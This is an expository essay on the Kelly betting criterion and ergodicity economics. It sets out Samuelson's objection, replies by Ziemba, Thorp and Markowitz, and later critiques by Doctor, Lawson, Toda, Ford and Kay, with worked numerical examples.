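How long the Kelly bettor takes to get ahead depends on the rival. After ten rounds with the multiplicative coin, she has a 62 per cent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes everything each round, and after a hundred rounds she has a 96 per cent chance. Against someone who stakes 12.5 per cent on the same tosses, she needs about 7,000 rounds to have a 99 per cent chance of being ahead. In Thorp's example of a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, 10,000 tosses give the Kelly bettor only about a 69 per cent chance of leading someone who stakes half as much. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that the long run can be very long for risky ventures, though a moderate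 number of plays may be enough when risk is low.

### From the theorem to the advice

These are theorems about what happens to people who bet in various ways. To turn them into advice, we need an argument like this one:

1. The bettor will face many rounds of independent, favourable bets whose odds she knows.
2. She can reinvest her winnings and choose how much to stake.
3. She prefers a strategy that almost surely ends up ahead.
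4. So she should stake the Kelly fraction.

The first two premises describe the decision problem, and the result depends heavily on them. Kelly imagines that the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but won't let him reinvest what he wins. He should then put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, and he will almost surely get ahead of anyone who divides it differently. The third premise is the same in both cases, but with additive repetition it leads to the choices of a risk-neutral person. Kelly could therefore write that his rule had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attached to his money. The logarithm appears because it is the quantity that adds up over compounding bets. (Ole Peters and his colleagues have extended this reasoning to other ways in which wealth can change.)

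The third premise is a preference, as Kelly and Breiman both more or less acknowledge. Kelly concedes that if the game stops after N bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. He then simply assumes that the gambler maximises growth. Breiman writes that how much to bet "depends, of course, on what our goal utility is", and names two goals that seem especially reasonable to him: reaching a given sum quickly and having a large fortune after a given number of plays.

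The wording of the premise also matters. Someone who cared only about her growth rate over an endless game would not mind throwing away half her money before the first toss, because a single loss does not change that rate. A preference for being ahead avoids this absurdity, since she would remain behind an otherwise identical player who had kept the money. But that preference does not depend on how far ahead or behind she finishes, which most people care about.

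### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson attacked the step from the theorem to the advice for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he rejected the idea that maximising growth over a long enough series of bets also maximises expected utility, or nearly does. He used a bet, reproduced on the teaching site Fight Finance, that turns each dollar into $2.70 or $0.30 with equal chances. Each round multiplies average wealth by 1.5 but typical wealth by 0.9. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he granted that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one", but he still preferred to act on his own tastes for risk.

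A person with linear utility stakes everything in every round of the multiplicative coin, whether there are ten rounds or ten million. If she enters the last round with wealth w and stakes a fraction f of it, her expected final wealth is w(1 + 0.05f), which is highest when f = 1. Each dollar she brings to that round is therefore worth $1.05 to her, so with two rounds left she again maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. She knows that she will probably end up with almost nothing and that a Kelly bettor will probably finish ahead of her.

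In letters to William Ziemba, a specialist in investment mathematics who defends the Kelly rule, Samuelson made the same point with three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet. Ziemba added a fourth, Victor, whose utility is linear. Suppose each has $100 and plays a hundred rounds of the multiplicative coin. The last two columns show the sure sum each would consider as good as playing.

| Investor | Utility of wealth w | Best stake | Value with own best stake | Value with the Kelly stake of 25% |
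|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | w | 100% | $13,150 | $346 |
| Tom | √w | 50% | $346 | $254 |
| Dick | ln w | 25% | $186 | $186 |
| Harriet | −1/w | about 12.5% | $136 | $100 |

By Harriet's own standard, following Kelly is exactly as good as not playing, however many rounds she plays, while each round at her own stake is worth about 0.3 per cent of her wealth. So the longer she plays, the more she loses by following Kelly instead of betting her own stake, and the same is true of Victor and Tom. The theorem is true of all four investors, and Dick will very probably finish ahead of the others if the game is long enough, but only Dick has a reason to bet as he does.

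Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, say that it is never advisable to stake more than the Kelly fraction, because doing so lowers both growth and security. That is good advice for anyone who cares only about growth and security. But Tom values great wealth more than Dick does, so he accepts slower growth and less security for a higher chance of it.

### Ziemba's and Thorp's replies

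Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He says that defenders of the Kelly rule never claimed it maximises every utility function, and that the objections are mainly a warning to understand the risks. His case for the rule is largely practical. In his simulation, a thousand Kelly bettors each started with $1,000 and made 700 favourable bets. The median bettor ended with $17,269, 166 had more than $100,000, and 870 made money. When they staked half the Kelly fraction, the median was $8,043 and only one passed $100,000, but 954 made money. These figures would help an investor choose between the two strategies, but her choice would still depend on how she weighs a chance of great wealth against a risk of loss.

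The most useful reply Ziemba reports is from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. Markowitz agreed that if a person's utility for final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, maximising growth may never come close to being best for her. But if her utility for the growth rate she achieves stays the same, the Kelly rule becomes best in the limit. In a long game her growth rate is almost certain once she has chosen her stake, so her attitude to risk hardly matters and she may as well choose the stake that gives the highest rate.

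This justifies the advice, but by replacing one preference with another. Someone who starts with $100 and has $200 after ten rounds has grown her money by about 7 per cent a round. If it took a thousand rounds, she has grown it by only about 0.07 per cent a round. On Markowitz's second assumption, she values the same $200 much less in the second case. A fund manager whose clients judge her on annual returns might well feel that way. A person who wants the money to buy a house has less reason to. Both could face the same coin tosses, so we can't derive a player's preference from the tosses alone.

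Thorp, a mathematician who used the Kelly rule to bet at blackjack and then to run an investment partnership, addresses his advice to "long term compounders", so he states part of the condition openly. He also answers critics who say that the long run never arrives. He points out that someone choosing between a game with a 1 per cent edge and one with a 1.1 per cent edge should choose the second, even though she would need two million bets to have an 84 per cent chance of doing better. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the Kelly bettor's lead builds slowly, but it doesn't answer Samuelson, because the game with the larger edge also has the higher average, whereas Victor has to give up most of his average to follow Kelly.

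Thorp found that most gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred to stake about half the Kelly fraction. Under his approximation, this gives up a quarter of the growth rate but reduces the chance of ever losing half one's starting money from 1/2 to 1/8. Part of the reason is that people tend to overestimate their edge, and staking too much does more harm than staking too little. A growth maximiser could stake less for that reason, but would not give up growth for psychological comfort, which Thorp also mentions.

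### The exchange on LessWrong

In early 2021 the same dispute arose on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. In *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM complained that people discussing the formula forget that it is useful because bets repeat. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 per cent each day. Its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave the owner with 99.99 per cent of her money. SimonM had little idea what his utility function was, but knew he wanted to be able to repeat his actions without risking ruin.

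A reply, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, argued that almost every case for the rule depends at some point on logarithmic utility. Repetition alone doesn't justify the rule, because when returns are independent, the expected product of two rounds' returns is the product of their expectations. Someone who maximises expected money therefore bets in every round as she would in a single one. If we find her behaviour crazy, we should conclude that our utility isn't linear in money, not that expected utility fails when bets repeat.

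The reply also questioned the appeal to typical outcomes. Suppose a bet on a coin toss returns three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails, and a player with $100 stakes half her money on each of a hundred tosses. Each head doubles her wealth and each tail halves it, so fifty heads leave her with $100. But 51 heads leave her with $400 and 49 with $25, and both results are almost as likely as fifty heads. The law of large numbers makes the share of heads predictable but not their exact number, so it gives her no reason to plan for the middle case. Maximising median wealth would give a reason, but a person who always did that would ignore what happened in the worst 49 per cent of cases.

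The author had hoped to show that people with many different utility functions would approach Kelly betting if they expected enough further bets. But Mossin showed that investors with power utility keep their own fixed proportions at every horizon, so expecting more bets does not move them toward Kelly betting.

The reply accepted only one of SimonM's arguments for the Kelly rule, on the grounds that the rule maximises the median. The argument was that no other strategy can beat the rule more than half the time. As stated, this is false. Suppose a rival with $100 bets on two tosses of the multiplicative coin. She stakes 26 per cent on the first toss, then 25 per cent after a head or 30 per cent after a tail.

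| Two tosses | Kelly bettor | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| head, head | $126.56 | $127.13 |
| head, tail | $101.25 | $101.70 |
| tail, head | $101.25 | $103.04 |
| tail, tail | $81.00 | $78.85 |

The rival wins three times out of four by accepting a worse result in the fourth case. Thorp notes a simpler example with a single toss of a coin that favours the player. Anyone who stakes more than the Kelly fraction finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor if the coin lands heads. These examples don't contradict Breiman's result, which is about essentially different strategies in the long run. But someone who mainly wanted to be richer than a Kelly bettor on a particular date would not simply place the same bets.

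The reply concludes that the case for Kelly is weaker than it had first seemed, but that Kelly is still a decent rule of thumb, since there is independent evidence that people's utility is roughly logarithmic in money. SimonM answered that he had been offering a heuristic for people who don't know their utility function. The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. A person can compare how Kelly bettors and Victor behave and find that she would rather bet like the Kelly bettors. She has then used the rule to discover her preferences rather than derive them from the bet.

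*When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, a later dialogue on the same forum, discusses finite games. Baker initially thought that someone with linear utility should bet cautiously in the early rounds, to protect the money needed for later ones, and boldly near the end. Another participant, Phil, suggested a hundred rounds of a double-or-nothing coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Baker tried to prove him wrong by working backwards from the last round, but found that the best strategy was to stake everything in every round. The player then has a 0.6¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing with 2¹⁰⁰ times her starting wealth and otherwise finishes with nothing, so her expected final wealth is about 80 million times what she started with.

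The participants then asked whether an infinite game would restore the case for the Kelly rule. If the utility of money has an upper limit, the player who stakes everything ends up with no money, while the Kelly bettor's utility approaches the limit. But as Phil observed, a player who follows the Kelly rule and never stakes more than a dollar also becomes infinitely rich, and so approaches the same limit. An endless game with bounded utility therefore rules out staking everything but doesn't single out the Kelly fraction.

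### Outside wealth, fixed sums and distant targets

Even with Dick's logarithmic utility, the best stake isn't always the one the Kelly rule gives for the money in play. Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility has $10,000 in savings and $100 in a betting account, which she cannot top up, and may play ten rounds. The Kelly rule applied to the account gives a stake of $25. But a quarter of her total wealth is $2,525, more than the account holds, so she should stake the whole account, at least until it becomes a large part of what she owns. To her, ten rounds of this are as good as having about $158 in the account for certain, compared with $113 if she stakes a quarter of the account each time. She will probably end up with less than $100 in the account, but she can easily afford the loss.

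A defender of the rule can say that she should have applied it to all her wealth, which is right if she plans to live on all of it. But someone has to decide which money counts, and the betting account compounds the same way whatever she decides. A player who expected thousands of rounds would have good reason to protect the account, because at the Kelly stake it would typically grow as large as her savings in about 740 rounds.

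Someone who needs a fixed sum by a deadline may have to abandon the rule. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) considers a gambler who must repay a loan shark within a set number of rounds or be killed. Suppose he has $100, owes $140 and has two tosses of the multiplicative coin left. Betting the Kelly stake on both tosses brings him to $126.56 at most, so he is certain to die. If he stakes $80 on the first toss and stops if he wins, he has an even chance of living.

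A gambler trying to reach a given sum by a deadline can bet more like Kelly when he has more time. For an even-money coin that favours the player, Breiman worked out the best possible chance of reaching the sum within n tosses, and proved that the Kelly bettor's chance gets arbitrarily close to it as n grows. The gambler's aim is the same with two tosses or two thousand, so the extra rounds explain why his best bets change. They don't help in a case Thorp gives, where a player who must turn $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money bets can succeed only by staking everything each time and winning all ten.

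The rule works best for a player who has no deadline and wants to reach a target as soon as possible on average. With a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* calculates that doubling $100 takes an average of 500 rounds if she bets a dollar each round, but only about 45 if she bets a tenth of her money. Breiman proved that, with some technical exceptions, the Kelly bettor's average time to reach any target exceeds the shortest possible by at most a fixed number of rounds, which is negligible for a distant target. She therefore has a reason to follow Kelly that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility, though it does depend on her wanting to minimise the average wait.

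The Kelly rule is only approximate close to the target. Breiman guessed that the best plan was to bet the Kelly fraction until one's wealth passed some threshold, and then bet just enough to reach the target with one win. Hayes (2011) disproved this in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*, using a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time and pays a profit of $2 for each dollar staked. The Kelly fraction is one half, so each win doubles the player's wealth and each loss halves it. Betting half is optimal if the player starts with a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on, of the target.

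Suppose, however, that she has $14 and wants $36. She needs six rounds on average if she always stakes half, and 4⅔ under any plan of Breiman's type. She can do better by first staking $5, which brings her to $24 if she wins and $9 if she loses. From $24 she needs two more rounds on average, and from $9, a quarter of the target, she needs six. Her average is then 1 + ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 6, or 4⅓ rounds.

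## Deriving the rule of choice from how wealth changes

Someone who wants to be almost sure of finishing ahead should maximise her average log wealth if her winnings compound, and her average wealth if they don't. Ole Peters and his colleagues have turned this into a general method. For any process by which wealth might change, they look for a function of wealth that suits the process, and assume that agents maximise the average change in that function. They offer this as a replacement for utility functions, since it aims to derive attitudes to risk from the decision problem alone, without asking the agent how she feels about risk. Peters and Alexander Adamou published a book on the approach in 2025.

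### Averages over a crowd and over time

If a large crowd plays the multiplicative coin, which turns each player's $100 into $150 or $60 on the first toss, their average wealth after that toss is about $105. This is an ensemble average, taken over many parallel histories at one moment, and it approaches the expected value as the crowd grows. A time average follows one player through many tosses. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* describes the programme as research that centres economics on the question of whether these two averages are the same.

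Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its average along a single history converges to that value with probability one. In the additive version of the coin toss, the change in a player's wealth meets both conditions. The player gains $50 or loses $40 on every toss, so the change averages $5 both across many players and over one long history. Her wealth itself is not ergodic, because its expected value rises with every toss.

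In the multiplicative version, even the change in dollars is not ergodic, since a player with $1,000 wins or loses ten times as much as a player with $100. But the change in the logarithm of a player's wealth is 0.405 for heads and −0.511 for tails, however rich she is. It averages −0.053 both across the crowd and over time. In the long run, a single player therefore loses about 5 per cent of her wealth a toss, while the crowd's average wealth grows by 5 per cent a toss.

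The average across players would matter to a player who could share in it. Suppose that players toss separate coins and divide all their money equally after every toss. With two players, typical wealth still shrinks by about 0.2 per cent a toss. With three it grows by about 1.6 per cent, and with a very large group by nearly 5 per cent. A person who bets alone cannot share in this way, so Peters and Gell-Mann think the expected value of her wealth is a poor guide to what will happen to her.

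Peters argues in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that expected utility theory makes "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that the theory assumes nothing about processes over time, because it applies even to a one-time choice by one person. The average serves only to rank lotteries, so nobody has to receive it. Doctor and colleagues are right about this, but Peters's proposed method could still be good, because it doesn't depend on his criticism.

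### From the process to the function

Peters and Adamou start from a criterion much like the one behind the Kelly rule. An agent should choose one wealth process over another if the probability that it leaves her wealthier approaches one as time passes.

To apply the criterion, Peters and Adamou need a measure of long-run growth. Dollars per year doesn't work, because if one account grows by 2 per cent a year and another by 3 per cent, the yearly gain in dollars increases without limit in both, and neither has a long-run average to compare. They therefore measure wealth x on a different scale, u(x). As long as u increases with wealth, whoever has more money also has a higher u.

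Peters and Adamou choose a scale for wealth on which changes are stationary, meaning that the probabilities of the possible changes stay the same over time, and independent, meaning that earlier changes don't influence later ones. By the law of large numbers, the average change along one history then converges to the expected change. They call a function that converts wealth to such a scale the ergodicity transformation of the process.

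1. Specify how wealth changes over time.
2. Find an increasing function u whose changes are stationary and independent.
3. Choose the option with the highest average change in u per unit of time.

When the bet repeats additively, u(x) = x and the agent gains an average of $5 a toss, so she should play. When it repeats multiplicatively, u(x) = ln x and the logarithm of her wealth falls by an average of 0.053 a toss, so she should refuse if she has to stake everything. Her aim is the same in both cases, and she needs no special concern about ending above $100. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that "no utility function is needed", although someone must still specify how the bet repeats.

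The function u depends on how wealth changes, so it is awkward to use for comparing options that change wealth in different ways. Suppose a player with $100 can either play the additive coin forever, on credit if necessary, or stake a quarter of her wealth on every toss of the multiplicative coin. No single u suits both. The original criterion favors the multiplicative coin because compound growth eventually overtakes steady gains, but her typical wealth from compounding takes about 535 tosses to catch up. If she wanted the money after a hundred tosses, she would typically have $186 from compounding and $600 from the additive coin.

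### Finding the function for other processes

Wealth can change in ways that are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. Peters and Adamou describe a general process in continuous time by the equation

dx = a(x)dt + b(x)dW

Here a(x) is the drift, the rate at which wealth tends to rise or fall when it equals x, and b(x) is the size of the random shocks at that level. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a period of length t has mean zero and variance t.

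A rule called Itô's lemma gives the corresponding equation for u(x):

du = [a(x)u′(x) + ½b(x)²u″(x)]dt + b(x)u′(x)dW

The term with u″ appears because equal shocks up and down do not cancel on a curved scale. This is why volatility lowers the average change in the logarithm. For the changes in u to be stationary and independent, neither coefficient may depend on wealth:

b(x)u′(x) = constant

a(x)u′(x) + ½b(x)²u″(x) = constant

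The first condition determines the shape of u by making u′(x) proportional to 1/b(x), so an extra dollar adds less to u at levels of wealth where the shocks are larger. The second condition holds only if the drift is compatible with that shape.

| Size of the shocks at wealth x | Ergodicity transformation | How an observer would describe the agent |
|---|---|---|
| the same at every x | x | risk neutral |
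| proportional to √x | √x | mildly risk averse |
| proportional to x | ln x | more risk averse |
| proportional to e^(−x) | e^x | risk seeking |

In the last row, shocks shrink as wealth grows. Let x be wealth in hundreds of dollars, and suppose that a fair coin moves e^x up or down by 1. A person with $100 goes to $131 or $54, while a person with $300 goes to about $305 or $295. The toss costs the poorer person $7 on average, but it leaves the average of e^x unchanged. With slightly better odds, she should accept the toss under this method, even though she would still lose money on average. Peters and Adamou explain that high wealth is "sticky" under such a process, so taking risks to reach it is worthwhile.

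They also run the procedure in reverse, from a utility function to a wealth process. Their most instructive example is the square root, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728. Suppose that u = √x follows Brownian motion with drift:

du = α dt + β dW

Since x = u², a small change in u changes wealth by 2u du + (du)². Over a short time, (du)² comes to β²dt, because the squares of the many tiny shocks add up to an almost fixed amount. Substituting √x for u gives

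dx = (2α√x + β²)dt + 2β√x dW

We can check this against the two conditions. With u′ = 1/(2√x), the product in the first condition is 2β√x/(2√x) = β, which is constant. In the second condition, the drift term is α + β²/(2√x) and the curvature term is −β²/(2√x), so they sum to α.

If a coin flip moves √x up or down by 1, a person with $100 ends up with $121 or $81, and a person with $10,000 ends up with $10,201 or $9,801. The second person's swings are about ten times as large, whereas they would be the same size under additive repetition and a hundred times as large under multiplicative repetition. The square root therefore suits a process between the two, at least while wealth stays well above zero. Brownian motion can go below zero but a square root cannot, so the correspondence fails for anyone who runs out of money.

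### Wealth processes with no such function

Solving the two conditions for the drift shows which processes have an ergodicity transformation. With α and β now standing for the two constants, the drift must satisfy

a(x) = (α/β)b(x) + ½b(x)b′(x)

A worker's savings can follow a process with no suitable u, though Peters and Adamou say such processes are "likely to be pathological". For example, a worker might save $30,000 of her wages every year in a fund with an average return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 18 per cent. The shocks are proportional to her savings, x, so the only candidate for u is the logarithm. Its average yearly change is 0.034 from the fund plus $30,000/x from her wages. The total is 0.33 when she has $100,000 and 0.064 when she has $1 million. Because it is not constant, no ergodicity transformation exists.

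In their examples, Peters and Adamou suggest additive change for a person with wages and no savings, and multiplicative change for a person with a lot of invested capital. The worker fits both descriptions at different ages. If she lived forever, her fund would grow far larger than her wages, and under the criterion of being ahead eventually, she would invest as though she had no wages. That is poor advice for someone thirty years from retirement, whose future earnings may be most of what she owns.

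Utility functions with an upper limit cause a different problem. Harriet, one of the investors in Samuelson's letters to Ziemba, has the utility function u = −1/w, which rises towards zero as wealth grows but never reaches it. Suppose she has $100, so that u = −0.01, and that her wealth grows without shocks. The method assumes that u grows steadily, so let it rise by 0.001 a year. She then has $200 after five years, $1,000 after nine and infinite wealth after ten. Peters and Adamou recommend avoiding bounded functions for this reason, but power utility with any γ above 1 also has an upper bound. The method therefore cannot explain Harriet's caution, or that of an investor with a γ of 3, as the best response to any realistic pattern of wealth growth.

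### A preference that everyone shares

Peters and Adamou state as their main premise that "all agents are assumed to have the same preference", which is to maximise the time-average growth rate of their wealth. The derivation is weak because the decision problem would not yield the agent's ranking of bets without this assumed preference.

This is a weak derivation, but it requires unusually few assumptions. A theorist who uses power utility has to measure γ for each person, whereas Peters and his colleagues have no parameter to adjust. Doctor and colleagues quote Peters: "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are." Stigler and Becker also wanted to explain differences in behavior by circumstances rather than tastes, but they left attitudes to risk unexplained.

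Peters and Adamou also write that their method assumes nothing about human psychology, and that any "growth-optimizing entities" would behave the same way. This is true, but only because an entity that optimises growth already has a preference for growth. Victor, whose utility is linear, understands the multiplicative coin perfectly and stakes everything on every toss. To show that he is making a mistake, Peters and his colleagues would need a reason for him to want growth.

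They suggest that an average over possible outcomes is irrelevant to a person because she lives through time and cannot share money with copies of herself in parallel worlds. But the long-run growth rate is also an average that no one receives, since nobody lives through an infinite series of tosses. A person who will toss a coin ten times gets one of eleven results. Peters and Gell-Mann accept part of this point, saying that their methods give little insight into a bet that is really made only once, such as a coin toss after which the player will die.

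The growth criterion may look more compelling than it is because it resembles a principle that hardly anyone rejects, which is that anyone who wants money should take an option that leaves them richer however the coin lands. The growth criterion requires only that the a person's probability of being richer approach one as the number of tosses grows, and it ignores how much they give up in the remaining cases. Victor will probably finish far behind a Kelly bettor, but he cares about the unlikely series of tosses in which he finishes far ahead, and nothing about the coin makes that preference mistaken.

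Peters and Gell-Mann propose defining rationality as maximising time-average growth. They also call this a null model, a simple baseline to test against behaviour. The null model is much easier to defend. Biologists can assume that an animal maximises its energy intake without claiming that it should, and they can drop the assumption if the animal does something else. Defining rationality this way implies that Victor is irrational, which is a judgement about what people should want.

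### Lawson's axioms

Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, asks what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for her to count as a growth maximiser, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for expected utility. The agent ranks whole wealth processes, and her ranking must satisfy five axioms.

- Consistency: she can compare any two processes, and her ranking is transitive.
- Continuity: if one process lies between two others in her ranking, some blends of the best and the worst rank above it and others rank below it.
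- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a blend of A and C to the same blend of B and C.
- Monotonicity: a process that gives at least as much money as another at every time, whatever happens, is at least as good.
- Ergodicity: she ranks one process above another exactly when wealth, measured on a suitable scale f, rises faster in the long run.

Lawson derives from these axioms that the decision maker ranks processes by the expected value of f, and that this expected value agrees with the time average. The first four axioms alone would let her use any of many increasing functions, depending on her taste for risk. The fifth removes this freedom by making the aim of growth a condition on her preferences.

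The other axioms also raise difficulties. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mix two lotteries by randomly selecting which one the agent faces. Lawson blends two processes by splitting money between them, as in a portfolio, so the independence axiom restricts how much the agent can gain from diversifying. Suppose she slightly prefers shares in an umbrella maker to shares in an ice cream maker. If she puts half her money in a raincoat company, the axiom requires her to prefer the umbrella maker for the other half, although the ice cream maker would protect her better against a dry summer.

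The continuity axiom also conflicts with the ergodicity axiom when wealth compounds. Suppose an investor can choose among three accounts that grow by 2, 3 and 4 per cent a year for certain. Continuity requires some blend of the best and worst accounts to rank below the middle one. But if she puts $1 in the 4 per cent account and $99 in the 2 per cent account, she will eventually have more than if she had put $100 in the middle account, though this will take nearly 480 years. The same is true of any blend with even a cent in the best account, so a growth maximiser ranks all such blends above the middle account. The conflict would disappear if she kept moving money to hold the proportions fixed, because the blend would then grow at a rate between 2 and 4 per cent.

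Lawson admits that "life is pre-asymptotic" and suggests a way to reintroduce differences between people. Suppose the wealth process gives f(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). An agent could use the same formula with λγ in place of γ, where λ is her own degree of caution. If the process gave √x, an agent with a λ of 1.5 would use the fourth root of x instead. She would accept slower growth in return for less risk, and economists would have to measure her λ as they now measure her γ.

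### Three rounds of growth

Doctor and colleagues argue that growth can be a bad aim even when wealth compounds. In their example, a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Each round | divides wealth by 1,000 for certain | multiplies wealth by 10 with a chance of 0.9999, and by 10^(−200,000) otherwise |
| After three rounds | a thousandth of a cent | $10 million, with a chance of 99.97% |
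| Average power of ten per round | −3 | about −19 |

Process A has the higher growth rate, because B's average is −200,000 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.9999, or about −19. But almost everyone would choose B, because A is certain to ruin her and B has a 99.97% chance of making her rich. Doctor and colleagues add that similar examples exist for any starting wealth and any finite number of rounds.

A defender of growth can answer that A is better in the long run. Over 10,000 rounds, B's disaster happens about once, and it wipes out as much as 200,000 good rounds would gain. By then, choosing A every time has divided her wealth by 10^30,000, while choosing B would typically have divided it by about 10^190,000. This is correct, but it doesn't help someone whose game ends after three rounds. *Nature Physics* published the criticism together with a reply by Peters (2020).

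The example also depends on absurdly small sums. If B's bad outcome left her with one cent, it would divide her $10,000 by only a million, B's average in the first round would be almost +1, and a growth maximiser would choose B. If it left her with nothing, B's growth rate would be minus infinity, and she would have to choose A however small the chance of disaster. So her choice under the rule can depend on whether a very unlikely disaster leaves her with a cent or with nothing, a difference hardly anyone would care about. The continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern excludes rejecting B however small the chance of losing everything.

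### Money to spend

Doctor and colleagues consider another objection more fundamental. People don't simply want to be as rich as possible when they die. They spend money throughout their lives, want to avoid sharp temporary falls in income, and spend more while raising children. One growth rate cannot capture all of this, and outcomes that are not quantities, such as a career chosen for its own sake, have no growth rate to maximise. The economist John Kay similarly argues in *Ergodicity* that agents are unlikely to be indifferent to the states they pass through as their wealth changes.

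Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, turns the objection into a problem for Peters and his colleagues to solve. An investor lives for three periods, say youth, middle age and retirement. In each period she may earn an income, and she chooses how much to spend and how to divide the rest between a safe asset and a risky one.

Suppose she earns $30,000 in youth, $50,000 in middle age and nothing in retirement, and can only keep her savings in cash that pays no interest. If each extra dollar of spending adds less utility than the last, and she values spending equally in all three periods, she should spend a third of her total income, about $26,667, in each period. If she wanted only to maximise the growth of her wealth, she would spend nothing.

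No one recommends that. A growth theorist could treat the investor's spending as a fixed expense, like rent, and advise her only on how to invest the rest. That would be reasonable for a fund that pays out a set amount each year. But the investor also has to decide how much to spend. The way her wealth changes determines how much a holiday now would slow its growth, but to judge whether the holiday is worth it, the theorist needs to know how she weighs it against a larger fortune later.

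### Can psychology be left out?

People interpreted the logarithm psychologically long before they interpreted it in terms of growth. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used it to explain why people would pay so little for a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. With logarithmic utility, a person with $1,000 would pay up to about $11 to play, and a millionaire about $21.

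Bernoulli thought that the logarithm described how people value money. Peters and Gell-Mann see it as the growth rate of wealth when gambles are repeated and their returns compound, and think that Bernoulli mistook a fact about growth for a fact about the mind. Both interpretations give the same prices, so we can't use the game to tell which is right. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, says that most economists don't particularly care about this puzzle, which has many other solutions. One is that the other party may be unable to pay the largest prizes. If prizes were capped at $1 million, the expected prize would be only about $21.

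In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that growth-optimal rules are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that any general theory of decision under uncertainty must include psychology.

Peters and ten others answered in the same journal with *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). According to them, Ford and Kay believe that the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, which would make its results trivial. They argue that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that this explains why its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory in experiments.

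Over a long enough period, an investor's average growth rate becomes almost certain while her wealth becomes wildly uncertain. Suppose she keeps all her wealth in shares with a volatility of 18 per cent. After a hundred years, the standard deviation of her average yearly growth rate is only 1.8 percentage points, but one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides her final wealth by about six. After 10,000 years, the standard deviation of her growth rate is 0.18 points, and the same degree of luck multiplies or divides her wealth by about 66 million. She can therefore ignore risk in the long run if she cares about her growth rate, but not if she cares about how much money she has. Which of these she cares about is a fact about her psychology, so Ford and Kay's main conclusion still holds even if the eleven authors are right about the uncertainty.

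The two sides also disagree about whether the theories are equivalent. Ford and Kay call the theories incompatible, whereas Hulme and colleagues attribute a "claim of equivalence" to Ford and Kay. Either description can be right, depending on whether one wealth process or several are considered. For one wealth process with an ergodicity transformation, maximising growth gives the same choices as maximising the expected value of that transformation. Across different processes, no single utility function of wealth after the next bet gives the same choices as maximising growth.

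In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay say that the eleven authors misinterpreted them and didn't answer their criticism. Ford has also written on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone who uses the theory needs a positive justification for it, beyond wanting to avoid the paradoxes of expected value, and that he doubts one exists.

Kay is more worried that agents rarely know enough to carry out the first step of the procedure. In *Ergodicity* he borrows Savage's distinction between small worlds, where all the options and possible outcomes are known, and large worlds, where they aren't. Barack Obama's decision to raid Osama bin Laden's compound belonged to a large world, since it was unique and nobody could list all its possible outcomes. Kay directs this criticism at expected utility theory, but it also applies to ergodicity economics, because an agent who can't list the outcomes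 can't specify a process for her wealth.

### What would count against it

Toda, a mathematical economist, calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable implications and, he argues, is therefore not falsifiable. But he concedes that it has at least one testable implication, namely that an investor who wants the highest long-run growth should invest in a risky asset the share of her wealth that Merton's formula gives when γ is 1.

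If shares have a volatility of 18 per cent and an expected return 5 points above the safe asset's, ergodicity economics implies that every investor should hold shares worth 154 per cent of her wealth, and so should borrow to buy them. Expected utility theory with power utility makes a looser prediction because nobody can observe an investor's risk aversion, γ, directly. It implies that if volatility doubled, each investor would cut her share to a quarter of its previous level, but it doesn't determine that level. Ergodicity economics does, so it is falsifiable and, on this problem, easier to refute than expected utility theory. Few savers borrow to buy shares, which suggests that its prediction is false for most people, unless they expect much lower returns or face limits on borrowing.

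Toda also checks the programme against Wikipedia's list of warning signs of pseudoscience. He complains of grandiose claims and a lack of progress since Kelly, and says that only three of Peters's 22 published papers appeared in journals even remotely related to economics. These complaints may explain why few economists have engaged with the programme, but they are not evidence about how people choose.

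The prediction that most clearly separates the two theories is that a person's attitude to risk will change when the process governing her wealth changes. When Toda wrote, Peters had cited only one experiment for it, from Copenhagen, which Doctor and colleagues had already criticised. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) has since reported strong evidence for such changes from a new experiment.

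## A changed utility function or a changed policy

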